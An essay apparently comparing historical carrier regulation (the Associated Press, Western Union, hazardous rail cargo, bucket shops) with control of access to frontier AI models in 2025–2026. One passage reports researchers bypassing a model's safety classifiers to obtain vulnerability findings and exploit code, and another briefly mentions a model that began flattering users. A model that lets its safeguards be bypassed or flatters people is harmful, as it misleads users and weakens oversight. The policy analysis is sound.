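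Members of the Associated Press went on blocking their competitors. In 1937 and 1938 the AP turned down the *Morning Sun* of Las Cruces, New Mexico, partly because members who owned newspapers there and in El Paso objected. The government finally sued under the antitrust laws after a similar dispute in Chicago between Marshall Field's *Sun* and Robert McCormick's *Tribune*.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that freedom of the press protected these rules. The Associated Press could still set conditions for membership, but it could no longer turn a newspaper away to protect an existing member from competition. McCormick asked Congress to overturn the decision, but it did not.

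Blanchard (1987) concludes that the Associated Press came out of the case stronger than before. A likely reason is that each newspaper it admitted brought in more money and local news, and had less need of a competing agency. The ruling helped newspapers that the Associated Press had shut out, but not anyone who wanted to replace it.

### How the telephone displaced the telegraph

The evidence that Western Union made its famous mistake of turning down the telephone is patchy. Nonnenmacher recounts that Alexander Graham Bell offered the company his 1876 patent for $100,000 and that it declined. Hochfelder found letters from Bell's main backer, Gardiner Hubbard, that suggest about a year of talks from October 1876, but Western Union's letterbooks contain no record of negotiations before February 1878.

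Western Union entered the telephone business using other inventors' patents, and Bell's company sued. They settled in 1879 by dividing the market. According to a newspaper article of the time, *Telephony And Involved Interests*, Bell got the telephone business for seventeen years and agreed to stay out of telegraphy, including the transmission of news.

The settlement also threatened Western Union's rivals. A telegraph company could use telephones to collect messages from customers, but Bell's contracts allowed Western Union to do this and restricted other companies from doing so. The *Inter Ocean* judges cited a Vermont case in which a court struck down such a restriction and held that a telephone company could not discriminate between customers.

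The 1879 agreement failed to keep Bell out of long-distance communication. In 1900 local calls still made up 97 per cent of the telephone business, and long-distance calls were expensive. A call from New York to Chicago cost more than a telegram until 1960, but by 1970 it cost less than half as much.

| New York to Chicago | Telegram | Three-minute call |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | $0.60 | $4.65 |
| 1950 | $0.75 | $1.50 |
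| 1960 | $1.45 | $1.45 |
| 1970 | $2.25 | $1.05 |

The telegram prices are for ten words, or fifteen from 1960 on. A caller could say far more in three minutes and get an answer at once, which is why many people switched to the telephone before the two prices were equal. Telegraph traffic peaked at 236 million messages in 1945 and fell to 70 million by 1970.

Bell's parent company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), had tried to combine the telephone and telegraph businesses. In 1909 it bought 30 per cent of Western Union's shares, enough to control it. The Postal Telegraph Company then lobbied for regulation, and so did independent telephone companies that wanted to connect to Bell's network. The government had just broken up Standard Oil, and AT&T feared it would be next. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T promised to sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone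 companies and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

The independents gained valuable access to Bell's long-distance lines. Before 1913, an independent's subscribers in a small town might have been unable to call a city where Bell ran the only exchange. Now they could, if their company paid Bell's charges. But the independents also had less reason to build a long-distance network of their own, and every call they sent over Bell's lines added to Bell's income. The commitment did not make Bell connect local calls to a competing exchange in the same town. A shop that wanted to reach every customer there might still have to pay for two telephones, and for anyone who could afford only one, the larger network was usually the safer choice.

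Connection on these terms therefore helped small companies survive without threatening Bell's lead. Kovarik adds that the Justice Department accepted AT&T's claim to be a natural monopoly in exchange for closer regulation. In 1918, Theodore Vail, the head of AT&T, was still calling for a "regulated monopoly" of both telephone and telegraph.

AT&T stayed in telegraphy after giving up Western Union. In 1931 it began a service that let businesses type messages to each other directly, and by 1938 it had 18 per cent of telegraph traffic. Federal regulators tried to preserve Western Union as a competitor and let it merge with the Postal Telegraph Company in 1943. In 1945 AT&T's revenue was $1.9 billion, about ten times what the country spent on domestic telegrams. Hochfelder concludes that by the 1960s Western Union offered AT&T only token competition.

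## How did carriers handle dangerous goods and harmful customers?

Some railway customers wanted to ship dynamite or chlorine, and some telegraph customers ran illegal betting shops. Such customers made a duty to serve everyone harder to defend, but lawmakers and judges seldom left carriers to decide alone whom to refuse.

### Explosives

Under the old common law, a carrier owed service only in the trade it offered, so a wagoner who had never offered to carry gunpowder could refuse it. A federal appeals court wrote in 1979 that these carriers "could pick and choose the goods which they would transport", but noted that railways usually had less freedom because the public depended on them.

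Accidents increased as railways carried more explosives in the nineteenth century. According to Aldrich (2011), in *Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances*, the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote some of the first rules for carrying explosives, but carriers later sought a federal law because of competition and because the rules were hard to enforce. Competition probably mattered because a powder maker could avoid one railway's strict packing rules by using a laxer line.

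The railways also had a joint Bureau of Explosives. Its undated leaflet *Some Advantages of Membership in Bureau of Explosives* told them that "however unwelcome the duty, a common carrier must transport the explosives" needed for commerce and construction. They had to take every practicable precaution.

In 1908 the U.S. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission ninety days to write safety rules for explosives. The Act set some rules itself. For example, a carrier could take laboratory samples of up to half a pound each, but no more than twenty in one vehicle and none in the part where paying passengers travelled. In 1921 Congress required the Commission's rules to follow "the best-known practicable means for securing safety in transit" and let it use the Bureau's services. The Bureau's staff knew the work, but they answered to companies that did not want the traffic.

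### Nuclear fuel and special trains

In the 1960s and 1970s, railways in the eastern United States left spent nuclear fuel out of their published tariffs and carried it only under individual contracts. In 1978 the Commission ordered them to publish rates. They did so, but only for special trains, which cost several times as much as regular service.

The fuel already travelled in shielded casks that weighed about 300,000 pounds each, and federal rules required armed escorts and approved routes. The Commission found that special trains were no safer in practice and cancelled the rates. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld this decision in *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1981).

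The judges agreed that a railway could charge for reasonable safety measures, provided the benefit was in proportion to the cost and the measure was an economical way to achieve that benefit. Where the safety agencies had already written comprehensive rules, the court presumed that expensive additional measures were unnecessary. A railway could still ask the Commission to approve a stricter practice if it could show the practice was reasonable.

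Of the railway disputes described here, this is the one in which safety comes closest to being a commercial pretext. The railways first tried to avoid the duty to carry the fuel, then set a price that would discourage anyone from shipping it. But the court did not accuse them of bad faith, and they may have honestly feared an accident. The Commission did not need to determine their motives, because it could reject the special trains on cost and safety alone.

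### Union Pacific and the chlorine

Chlorine is used to purify water and to make paper and plastic pipe. It is also a "toxic inhalation hazard", a material whose vapour can kill people who breathe it. In January 2005 a collision on the Norfolk Southern Railway in Graniteville, South Carolina, ruptured a tank car of chlorine. The gas killed nine people and sent more than five hundred to hospital. American railways moved about 100,000 carloads of such materials a year, according to *Common Carriage and Liability in the Rail Transportation* (Foland, 2009). Foland believed the railways would have refused all of these shipments if the law had let them.

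Union Pacific tried to refuse some of this traffic in 2009. US Magnesium, a company in Utah, wanted to send chlorine to Louisiana and Texas. According to the Surface Transportation Board (2009), the Commission's successor, the trips would average 1,900 miles and pass through several large cities, including two that the government classed as high-threat areas. Union Pacific would not quote a price and asked the Board whether it had to. The railroad argued that the buyers had adequate supplies of chlorine closer to them, that the shipments were unsafe, and that carrying them might conflict with federal safety and security policies.

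Watson reported in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* that the Transportation Department and the Transportation Security Administration, which were responsible for the relevant policies, both opposed Union Pacific's request to decline hazardous materials. CSX was the only other railway that supported it.

The Board ruled in June that Union Pacific had to quote rates and carry the chlorine. Federal law required service "on reasonable request", and whether a request was reasonable depended on the facts. But once the responsible agencies had issued comprehensive safety rules for a cargo, a railway had to carry it unless it could prove that the rules were inadequate in its case. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Decision on UP Petition* (2009) quotes the Board's reasons for finding that Union Pacific had not proved this. The railway had not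 backed up its claim about closer suppliers, and it had carried US Magnesium's chlorine to two of the refused destinations in the previous two years. The Transportation Security Administration had also told the Board that the risks were "appropriately mitigated".

The ruling made it harder for a railway to call unprofitable traffic unsafe, but it relied heavily on the agencies' rules. Rules on tank cars and routes make each trip safer but don't address whether the trip is necessary. Union Pacific had raised that question, and the Board rejected its argument partly for lack of evidence.

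A railway that cannot refuse a cargo can still drive the customer away with a high price. In January 2010 the Surface Transportation Board found that Union Pacific was charging US Magnesium too much to send chlorine to two towns in Arizona, and ordered new rates (Surface Transportation Board, 2010). US Magnesium could recover up to $1 million over five years. Union Pacific told Railway Age that its rates should reflect the costs and risks of the cargo, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling.

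The duty to carry dangerous goods could also keep out newcomers. In 2011 James Riffin and Eric Strohmeyer applied to run about 800 feet of track in New Jersey and to carry everything except toxic inhalation hazards, which they said would cost too much to insure. The Surface Transportation Board rejected the application because such exceptions would leave gaps in the national network. It added that a railway could excuse itself from the duty only by abandoning a line, discontinuing service on it or declaring an embargo. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *James Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board* (2013). Riffin argued that lighter duties would make it easier to enter the business, but the court said he had raised the point too late and that it was for the Board to decide.

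### Who pays for an accident?

The Board did not decide in 2009 who should pay if the chlorine leaked. The railways' trade association had raised the issue, but Union Pacific had not, so the Board only acknowledged it in a footnote.

Courts disagreed about when railways should pay for accidents involving dangerous cargo. Some held that a railway that had to accept a cargo should pay only if its negligence caused the accident. Others considered the cargo exceptionally dangerous and imposed strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took proper care. Foland, who had worked at the railway Norfolk Southern for five years, argued that railways should not bear the full cost of accidents involving cargo they could not refuse.

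The problem is partly that an accident can happen before the railway has collected enough to pay for it. If one carload in a million causes a $2 billion accident, the expected loss is $2,000 a carload. A railway that moves 20,000 carloads a year can expect one such accident every fifty years, and adding $2,000 to each bill brings in $40 million a year. But if the accident happens in the third year, the railway has collected at most $120 million. It needs insurance or some other way to share the loss, even if its rates cover the average risk.

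The Association of American Railroads' *Hazmat Common Carrier Obligation Fact Sheet* (2023) points out that railways usually do not own the tank cars and that shippers choose where the cargo starts and ends. The American Chemistry Council's *Railroad Liability and Insurance Requirements for Shipments of Hazardous Materials* (2023) argues that railways are best placed to reduce the risks of transport. Both arguments have merit, because a shipper can pay for a stronger tank car and a railway can maintain its track. Putting the whole cost of an accident on one side therefore gives the other less reason to be careful.

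The Council wrote to the Board in September 2023, seven months after a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. It complained that most of the largest railways now required shippers of toxic gases to carry insurance and to indemnify the railways, or cover some of their losses. According to the trade magazine Progressive Railroading, the Council said that many shippers with access to only one railway had little choice but to agree. A railway that had to accept the cargo could therefore pass much of the risk to the shipper. The Board had said in 2009 that it could decide whether such terms were reasonable.

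### The bucket shops

Telegraph companies had a different problem, because some customers did harm with the information they received. Bucket shops, for example, took bets on the prices of grain and other commodities. A customer might "buy" 1,000 bushels of wheat at 80 cents each and put down $20. If the price rose to 83 cents, the shop owed a profit of $30. If it fell to 78 cents, the shop kept the $20. Nobody delivered any wheat. The shop needed current prices because a customer who heard of a rise before the shop did could place a bet that was certain to win.

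The most important grain prices came from the Chicago Board of Trade, a private exchange with about two thousand members. For years it let Western Union collect prices on its trading floor and sell them to anyone. In August 1883 it began employing its own reporters and sending the prices only to customers it approved. The reporters cost the exchange $10,000 a year, and Western Union paid it $9,000 a year for the prices.

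A grain dealer that was about to lose the service sued, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in its favour in *New York and Chicago Grain and Stock Exchange v. Board of Trade* (1889). Following *Munn*, the court held that prices could be private property and still be "affected with a public interest". The Board of Trade had encouraged the grain trade to rely on instant prices, and a dealer without them could not trade safely. The Board could stop selling the prices, but while it sold them it had to supply everyone who wanted them "for lawful purposes", on the same terms. The judges thought the 1883 change was meant to give the Board a monopoly on the news.

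Illinois had outlawed bucket shops in 1887, but the case contained no evidence that the dealer ran one. There was plenty of such evidence in *Central Stock and Grain Exchange v. Board of Trade* (1902). One customer had sometimes traded 50,000 or 100,000 bushels in a day with the Central Exchange without ever receiving or delivering any grain. The company had also promised in its contract for the prices that it would not run a bucket shop. The Illinois Supreme Court let the Board of Trade cut off its access to the prices.

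The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co* (1905). By then, telegraph companies sent applications for the prices to the Board of Trade to investigate, and approved customers had to sign a contract. Two companies that had refused to sign were getting the prices anyway, so the Board of Trade sued to stop them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the collection of prices "stands like a trade secret". Because the Board of Trade could have kept the prices to itself, it could also share them on condition that nobody passed them to bucket shops.

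| | 1889 | 1902 | 1905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the customer ran a bucket shop | None | Strong | Not proved |
| Did the customer accept conditions? | Offered to follow reasonable rules | Agreed, then broke its promise | Refused |
| Winner | The customer | The exchange | The exchange |

Differences in the facts explain much of the change. The 1889 ruling had protected only lawful uses, so the Illinois court could refuse to help a bucket shop in 1902 without abandoning that ruling. In 1905 Holmes said he did not need to decide whether the 1889 ruling was right, because the customers before him had neither offered to pay nor accepted any rules. But he also started from the exchange's right to keep its prices private, whereas the Illinois judges had based a duty to serve on the trade's dependence on those prices. Three justices dissented, including Brewer, who had written the 1901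 *Call* opinion on equal telegraph rates.

The exchange also had a commercial motive, since bucket shops competed with its members for customers. Its opponents called it the greatest bucket shop because at least three-quarters of the trades in its grain pit ended without anyone handing over grain. Holmes answered that these trades were binding contracts, which members often settled by offsetting one against another. An exporter, for example, might sell wheat for future delivery to guard against a fall in price, then cancel the contract with an opposite one.

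This difference is real, but the exchange may still have had mixed motives. Holmes found no proof that it wanted to shut out everyone who did not trade through its members, and he left open whether that would have been legal. In the chlorine dispute, safety agencies with no stake in the traffic had judged the danger, whereas the Board of Trade investigated applicants who might compete with its own members. Rejected applicants could still go to court, but this was less likely to help after 1905. Financial History magazine (2018) reports that bucket shops faded away in the years after the ruling.

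## Who controls access to frontier models now?

The companies that develop frontier models mostly decide who may use them, much as the Chicago Board of Trade decided who could receive its price quotes. They control access through contracts, price lists and automatic safety filters, and they have no common-carrier duties under American law. In June 2026 the federal government also began to make some of these decisions. It caused one developer to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a public launch.

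### Three sellers and their prices

Businesses that pay for models through an API buy mostly from three companies. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of this spending, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites these figures as evidence of a concentrated market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had an interest in a high figure for that company. The shares also change quickly. OpenAI had about half the market at the end of 2023.

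No seller dominates this market as Western Union once dominated the telegraph. A customer that Anthropic turns away can go to OpenAI or Google, or run an open-weight model, though the substitute may not work as well.

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, at $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it returned. That was twice the price of the company's next most advanced model, Opus 4.8, according to Nolan (2026). A user who sent 200,000 tokens and got 20,000 back would have paid $3 with Fable 5 and $1.50 with Opus 4.8.

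A price list like this resembles a published tariff, except that the law does not stop a developer from secretly giving one customer a discount, which would be a modern rebate. Ramzanali and Rajan give a reason to expect favouritism. OpenAI's investment fund owns part of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI gains if Harvey beats other legal startups. But they do not show that Harvey paid less or got better service than its competitors.

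There is firmer evidence of favouritism in the supply of computer chips. The Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for its best chips in order to supply a partner that develops models. The 1887 Act restricted this kind of favouritism in railway service, as well as favouritism in price.

### The Windsurf cut-off

Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. It let users choose among several companies' models and recommended Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

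About a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was withdrawing nearly all of its direct capacity for three Claude models. Windsurf's response, Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), says it had less than a week's notice. Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough for everyone, so it stopped supplying the three models to free and trial users unless they paid Anthropic directly through their own accounts. Paying subscribers kept the models but faced possible shortages. Windsurf also cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to steer people towards it. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports of frustrated users, some of whom moved to a competitor.

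Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned limited computing resources, according to The Decoder. Windsurf's chief executive replied that his company had wanted to pay "for the full capacity", The American Bazaar reports.

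A carrier could lawfully refuse a passenger when the coach was full, so a real shortage of computing capacity would be reasonable grounds for limiting access. But it would not explain why Anthropic limited Windsurf's access in particular. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Anthropic had a further motive, because it sold a competing coding agent, Claude Code.

Later events help distinguish these motives. OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which made its own coding agent, bought the rest of the company. The press reported Cognition's purchase on 14 July, and by 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to weaken competing coding agents, it would have had as much reason to refuse Cognition. The timing fits Kaplan's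 remark about OpenAI better, although Anthropic was also adding computing capacity and may have had more to sell by then.

In the Windsurf case, Anthropic partly refused to serve a willing customer. This resembles the Associated Press's attempt to punish the *Inter Ocean* for buying news from a rival agency. Anthropic's condition was looser, because Windsurf had always sold access to competing models, and Anthropic reduced its supply only when a competitor was about to own Windsurf.

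### Blocking a customer's customer

In January 2026 Anthropic stopped a competitor, xAI, from using Claude through the coding agent Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan, who want Congress to ban such cut-offs, call this an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper. They report no reply from any of the three companies. The headline of the VentureBeat article they cite described the usage as "unauthorized", so Anthropic may have been enforcing its terms of service.

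The Board of Trade used a similar method when it let telegraph companies distribute its prices only to customers it approved. The Board said it wanted to keep the prices away from illegal betting shops. Nobody has accused xAI of anything comparable in this dispute, and its rivalry with Anthropic makes a commercial motive more likely.

### One model with different safeguards

Some models reach selected customers long before the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The company withheld the model from the public but shared it with organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June the programme had about 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. OpenAI had a similar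 programme, Daybreak.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. It described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests. If they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 has no such restriction on cybersecurity. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. Glasswing members got more capability than the public at the same price per token.

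The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but they sometimes flagged harmless work. An Anthropic manager explained in the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) that a college student who asked for help finding flaws in code would get an answer from Opus 4.8. The classifiers apply to a request regardless of who sends it, just as the old rules for packing explosives applied to any sender's cargo.

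Glasswing works differently, because admission depends on who the customer is. Like the Board of Trade, Anthropic chooses who gets a sensitive service, and it could use that choice to keep out competitors. But its partners include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own models. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not plan to shut out rivals, though it is weaker because all three have also invested in Anthropic.

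Fable 5's classifiers also detect distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Anthropic says it is worried about developers in authoritarian countries, who might release a copy without safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic's business by making it harder for any competitor to copy Fable 5 cheaply.

Usage limits are easier to defend as a response to scarcity. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, so it gave API customers full access from the first day but planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June. After that date, subscribers would pay for what they used. These limits depended on the type of plan and, unlike the Windsurf decision, did not single out a company.

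### The government steps in

In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

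Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. It asked for up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in the draft. Tom's Hardware reports that three agencies, including the National Security Agency, were to build a classified benchmark to determine which models qualified. Developers who took part could "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The order also said that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing.

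Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under the export control laws, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos or Fable models. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, three days after their launch.

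The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order withdrew Fable 5 but left the ability that had caused the alarm available in other models. However, Anthropic had a stake in this finding, and the government may have had concerns that it did not disclose.

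In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the government's method but did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The company asked for a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

The restrictions came off in stages:

- **26 June:** Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported. On the same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only for a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government.
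- **30 June:** The government lifted the export controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.
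- **8 July:** The news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict GPT-5.6, according to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". RANE (2026) reports that the company said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", but went along with it as the best way to reach a wider release.

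### Was using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on an unusual reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

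The legal question is whether Anthropic "releases" technology when it answers a foreigner's request. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says this is hard to argue because the user receives a reply but never sees the model's parameters. The government's best counterargument is that someone with enough replies can train a partial copy of the model, a process called distillation. But the export rules already allow something similar. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

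An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The restrictions ended a week later. If the courts accept the department's reading in a later case, the department could decide which foreigners may use any American model covered by the export rules. If the courts reject that reading, the government will have to rely on the companies' cooperation or on a new law.

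### A licence in all but name?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, without explicit authority from Congress, by deciding what tests they must pass, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The Center often criticizes the administration, which Conner distrusts partly because of its separate legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. But he accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos.

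*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a report from mid-July, says the administration had begun to dictate which organisations got the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The White House rejects this description. According to the same report, an official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

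The official's denial is hard to reconcile with the launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request and offered widely only once officials agreed. Conner infers that the company feared being treated like Anthropic. He has no direct evidence of a threat, but two weeks earlier OpenAI had seen what the government could do to a model already on sale.

This is the closest of the present arrangements to entry control. The Interstate Commerce Commission required truckers to get a licence and often limited them to certain kinds of customer, and GPT-5.6 also began with a restricted list of customers. But the Commission acted under a statute and considered whether the public needed another trucker, while the government now considers whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. In that respect, the events of June look more like the chlorine dispute with the roles reversed.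 The government made Union Pacific carry a dangerous cargo it wanted to refuse, whereas in June it stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from serving the public.

In early August the administration finished the testing framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American companies' open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Submitting a model for testing is voluntary, but industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised a safety concern.

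*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had still not published the framework. As a result, it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The 1887 Act required railways to display their prices at every station, but a company that wants to buy a new AI model cannot look up the rules that may delay its access.

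## Are frontier models like railways and telegraphs?

Many customers of the old carriers had only one carrier to choose from. A small-town shipper often had one railway, and the *Lincoln Daily Call* said it could get Associated Press reports only over Western Union's wires. A company that wants a frontier model can usually choose among several sellers. This weakens the case for some of the old rules but hardly affects the case for others.

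| | Railways | Telegraphs | Frontier models | Historical lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Track is expensive, an extra ton is cheap | Lines are expensive, an extra message is cheap | Training is expensive, but so is answering millions of requests | Weaker case for capping prices |
| Suppliers | Often one in a small town, several between cities | One dominant company from 1866 | A few leaders, with many developers close behind | Weaker case for treating the seller as a monopoly |
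| Switching | Impossible for many small towns | Difficult on most routes | Usually possible, sometimes with a loss of quality | Weaker case for a general duty to serve |
| Network effects | Moderate, through connecting lines | Strong, because each new office made the network more useful | Weak so far | Weaker case for compulsory connection |
| Replacement by new technology | Took decades | Took decades | Takes months | Stronger warning against rules that outlast their purpose |
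| Capacity | Short at busy times | Limited by the number of wires | Often short | Stronger case against favouritism in service |
| Uniformity | Fairly high for bulk freight | High, though press and night rates differed | Low | Equal treatment is harder to define |
| Vertical integration | Some railways owned coal mines | Western Union favoured its ally, the Associated Press | Developers compete with their own customers | Stronger case for structural separation |
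| Content | The railway delivers goods unchanged | The company delivers messages unchanged | The model writes the answer | Weaker case for a duty to deliver everything |

### Is one supplier cheaper than two?

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a whole market at a lower total cost than two or more could. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) argued that some machine-learning systems fit this description. Training a system is expensive but each answer afterwards costs little, so the average cost per answer falls as more people use it. Users also supply data, so the first company in a market can train on its customers' questions before its rivals have any customers.

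Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied the argument to large general-purpose models. They added that a developer can spread its costs over several products, and that newcomers struggle to get enough skilled staff, data and computing power. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, but competition among less capable ones to be intense. If one or a few companies came to control the frontier, governments might need to regulate them like public utilities.

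How much this matters depends on the fixed cost's share of the total. In the earlier railway example, one line carried 100,000 tons for $1 million. If two lines split that traffic, the total rises to $1.9 million, because each company spends $900,000 on its own track. The fixed cost seems to be a smaller share for models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites estimates of about $1 billion to train OpenAI's GPT-5 and suggests that answering users' requests costs perhaps $5 billion. On these rough figures, one company could do the work for $6 billion and two for $7 billion.

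One company can still serve the model market at a lower cost than two, so the market meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly. But a second developer adds only 17 per cent to the total cost, compared with 90 per cent for a second railway. Customers might be willing to pay that much for better products.

The comparison probably understates the cost of competition because it includes only a single training run, while developers also pay for research, failed experiments and the next model. If all this brought the fixed cost to $5 billion, a second company would raise the total cost from $10 billion to $15 billion, or by half.

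In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, RAND researchers Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) consider cost alongside sunk costs, network effects and whether the product is homogeneous, meaning much the same whoever sells it. Models fit this last condition poorly. One may be better at writing code and another at mathematics, so a customer may want both. These differences make it harder for one company to take the whole market, but they can also leave some customers dependent on one seller if their software works well only with that seller's model.

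Few markets would pass a strict test for natural monopoly. McNish (2026) complains that the concept has become "a unicorn", easy to describe in theory but impossible to find in the real world, and proposes a new five-part test for when to regulate such a monopoly.

The argument from user data is now weaker than the argument from cost. Goldstein and Salib note that developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for the successful attempts. Good practice problems matter more for this kind of training than a large number of users. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began to flatter people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), published by the Mercatus Center, also argues that competition authorities have overstated the danger of data keeping out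 new competitors. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models start to learn practical trades by watching people work.

### After OpenAI's early lead

When Vipra and Korinek described the market in July 2023, OpenAI was the clear leader, but it soon lost that position. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found fierce competition, though they still saw a risk that a few companies would pull ahead permanently. In *Neural Network Effects*, their summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), they counted 14 companies with frontier models in October 2024.

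*Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of developers with at least one model that was the best available at its price rose from two to eight in three years. A model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. From January 2024 to April 2026, the price of using a language model fell by nearly 80 per cent after adjusting for quality.

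Falling prices alone do not prove that a market is competitive, since Western Union's charges fell steeply while it dominated the telegraph. The changes of leader among frontier AI developers are better evidence of competition, because Western Union never lost its lead to another telegraph company.

Customers' bills may also fall less than the price index. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80 per cent but a company's agents use ten times as many tokens, its bill doubles.

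Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's older and weaker GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research, but anyone building a similar model can now reuse much of it.

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why rivals catch up so cheaply. First, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If the cost of railway track had fallen as quickly, a $900,000 line would have cost a newcomer $112,500 two years later. Second, each further improvement at the frontier takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a developer that spends far less may end up only slightly behind.

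*Lessons from Telegraph and Railway Regulation for Access to Frontier AI Models* puts open-weight models about six months behind the frontier in 2026. The figure is rough, since the source cited for it is a *Time* article from November 2024. It also depends on whether the frontier includes models that developers have withheld. If developers keep their best models back, open-weight models are further behind than a comparison of released models suggests.

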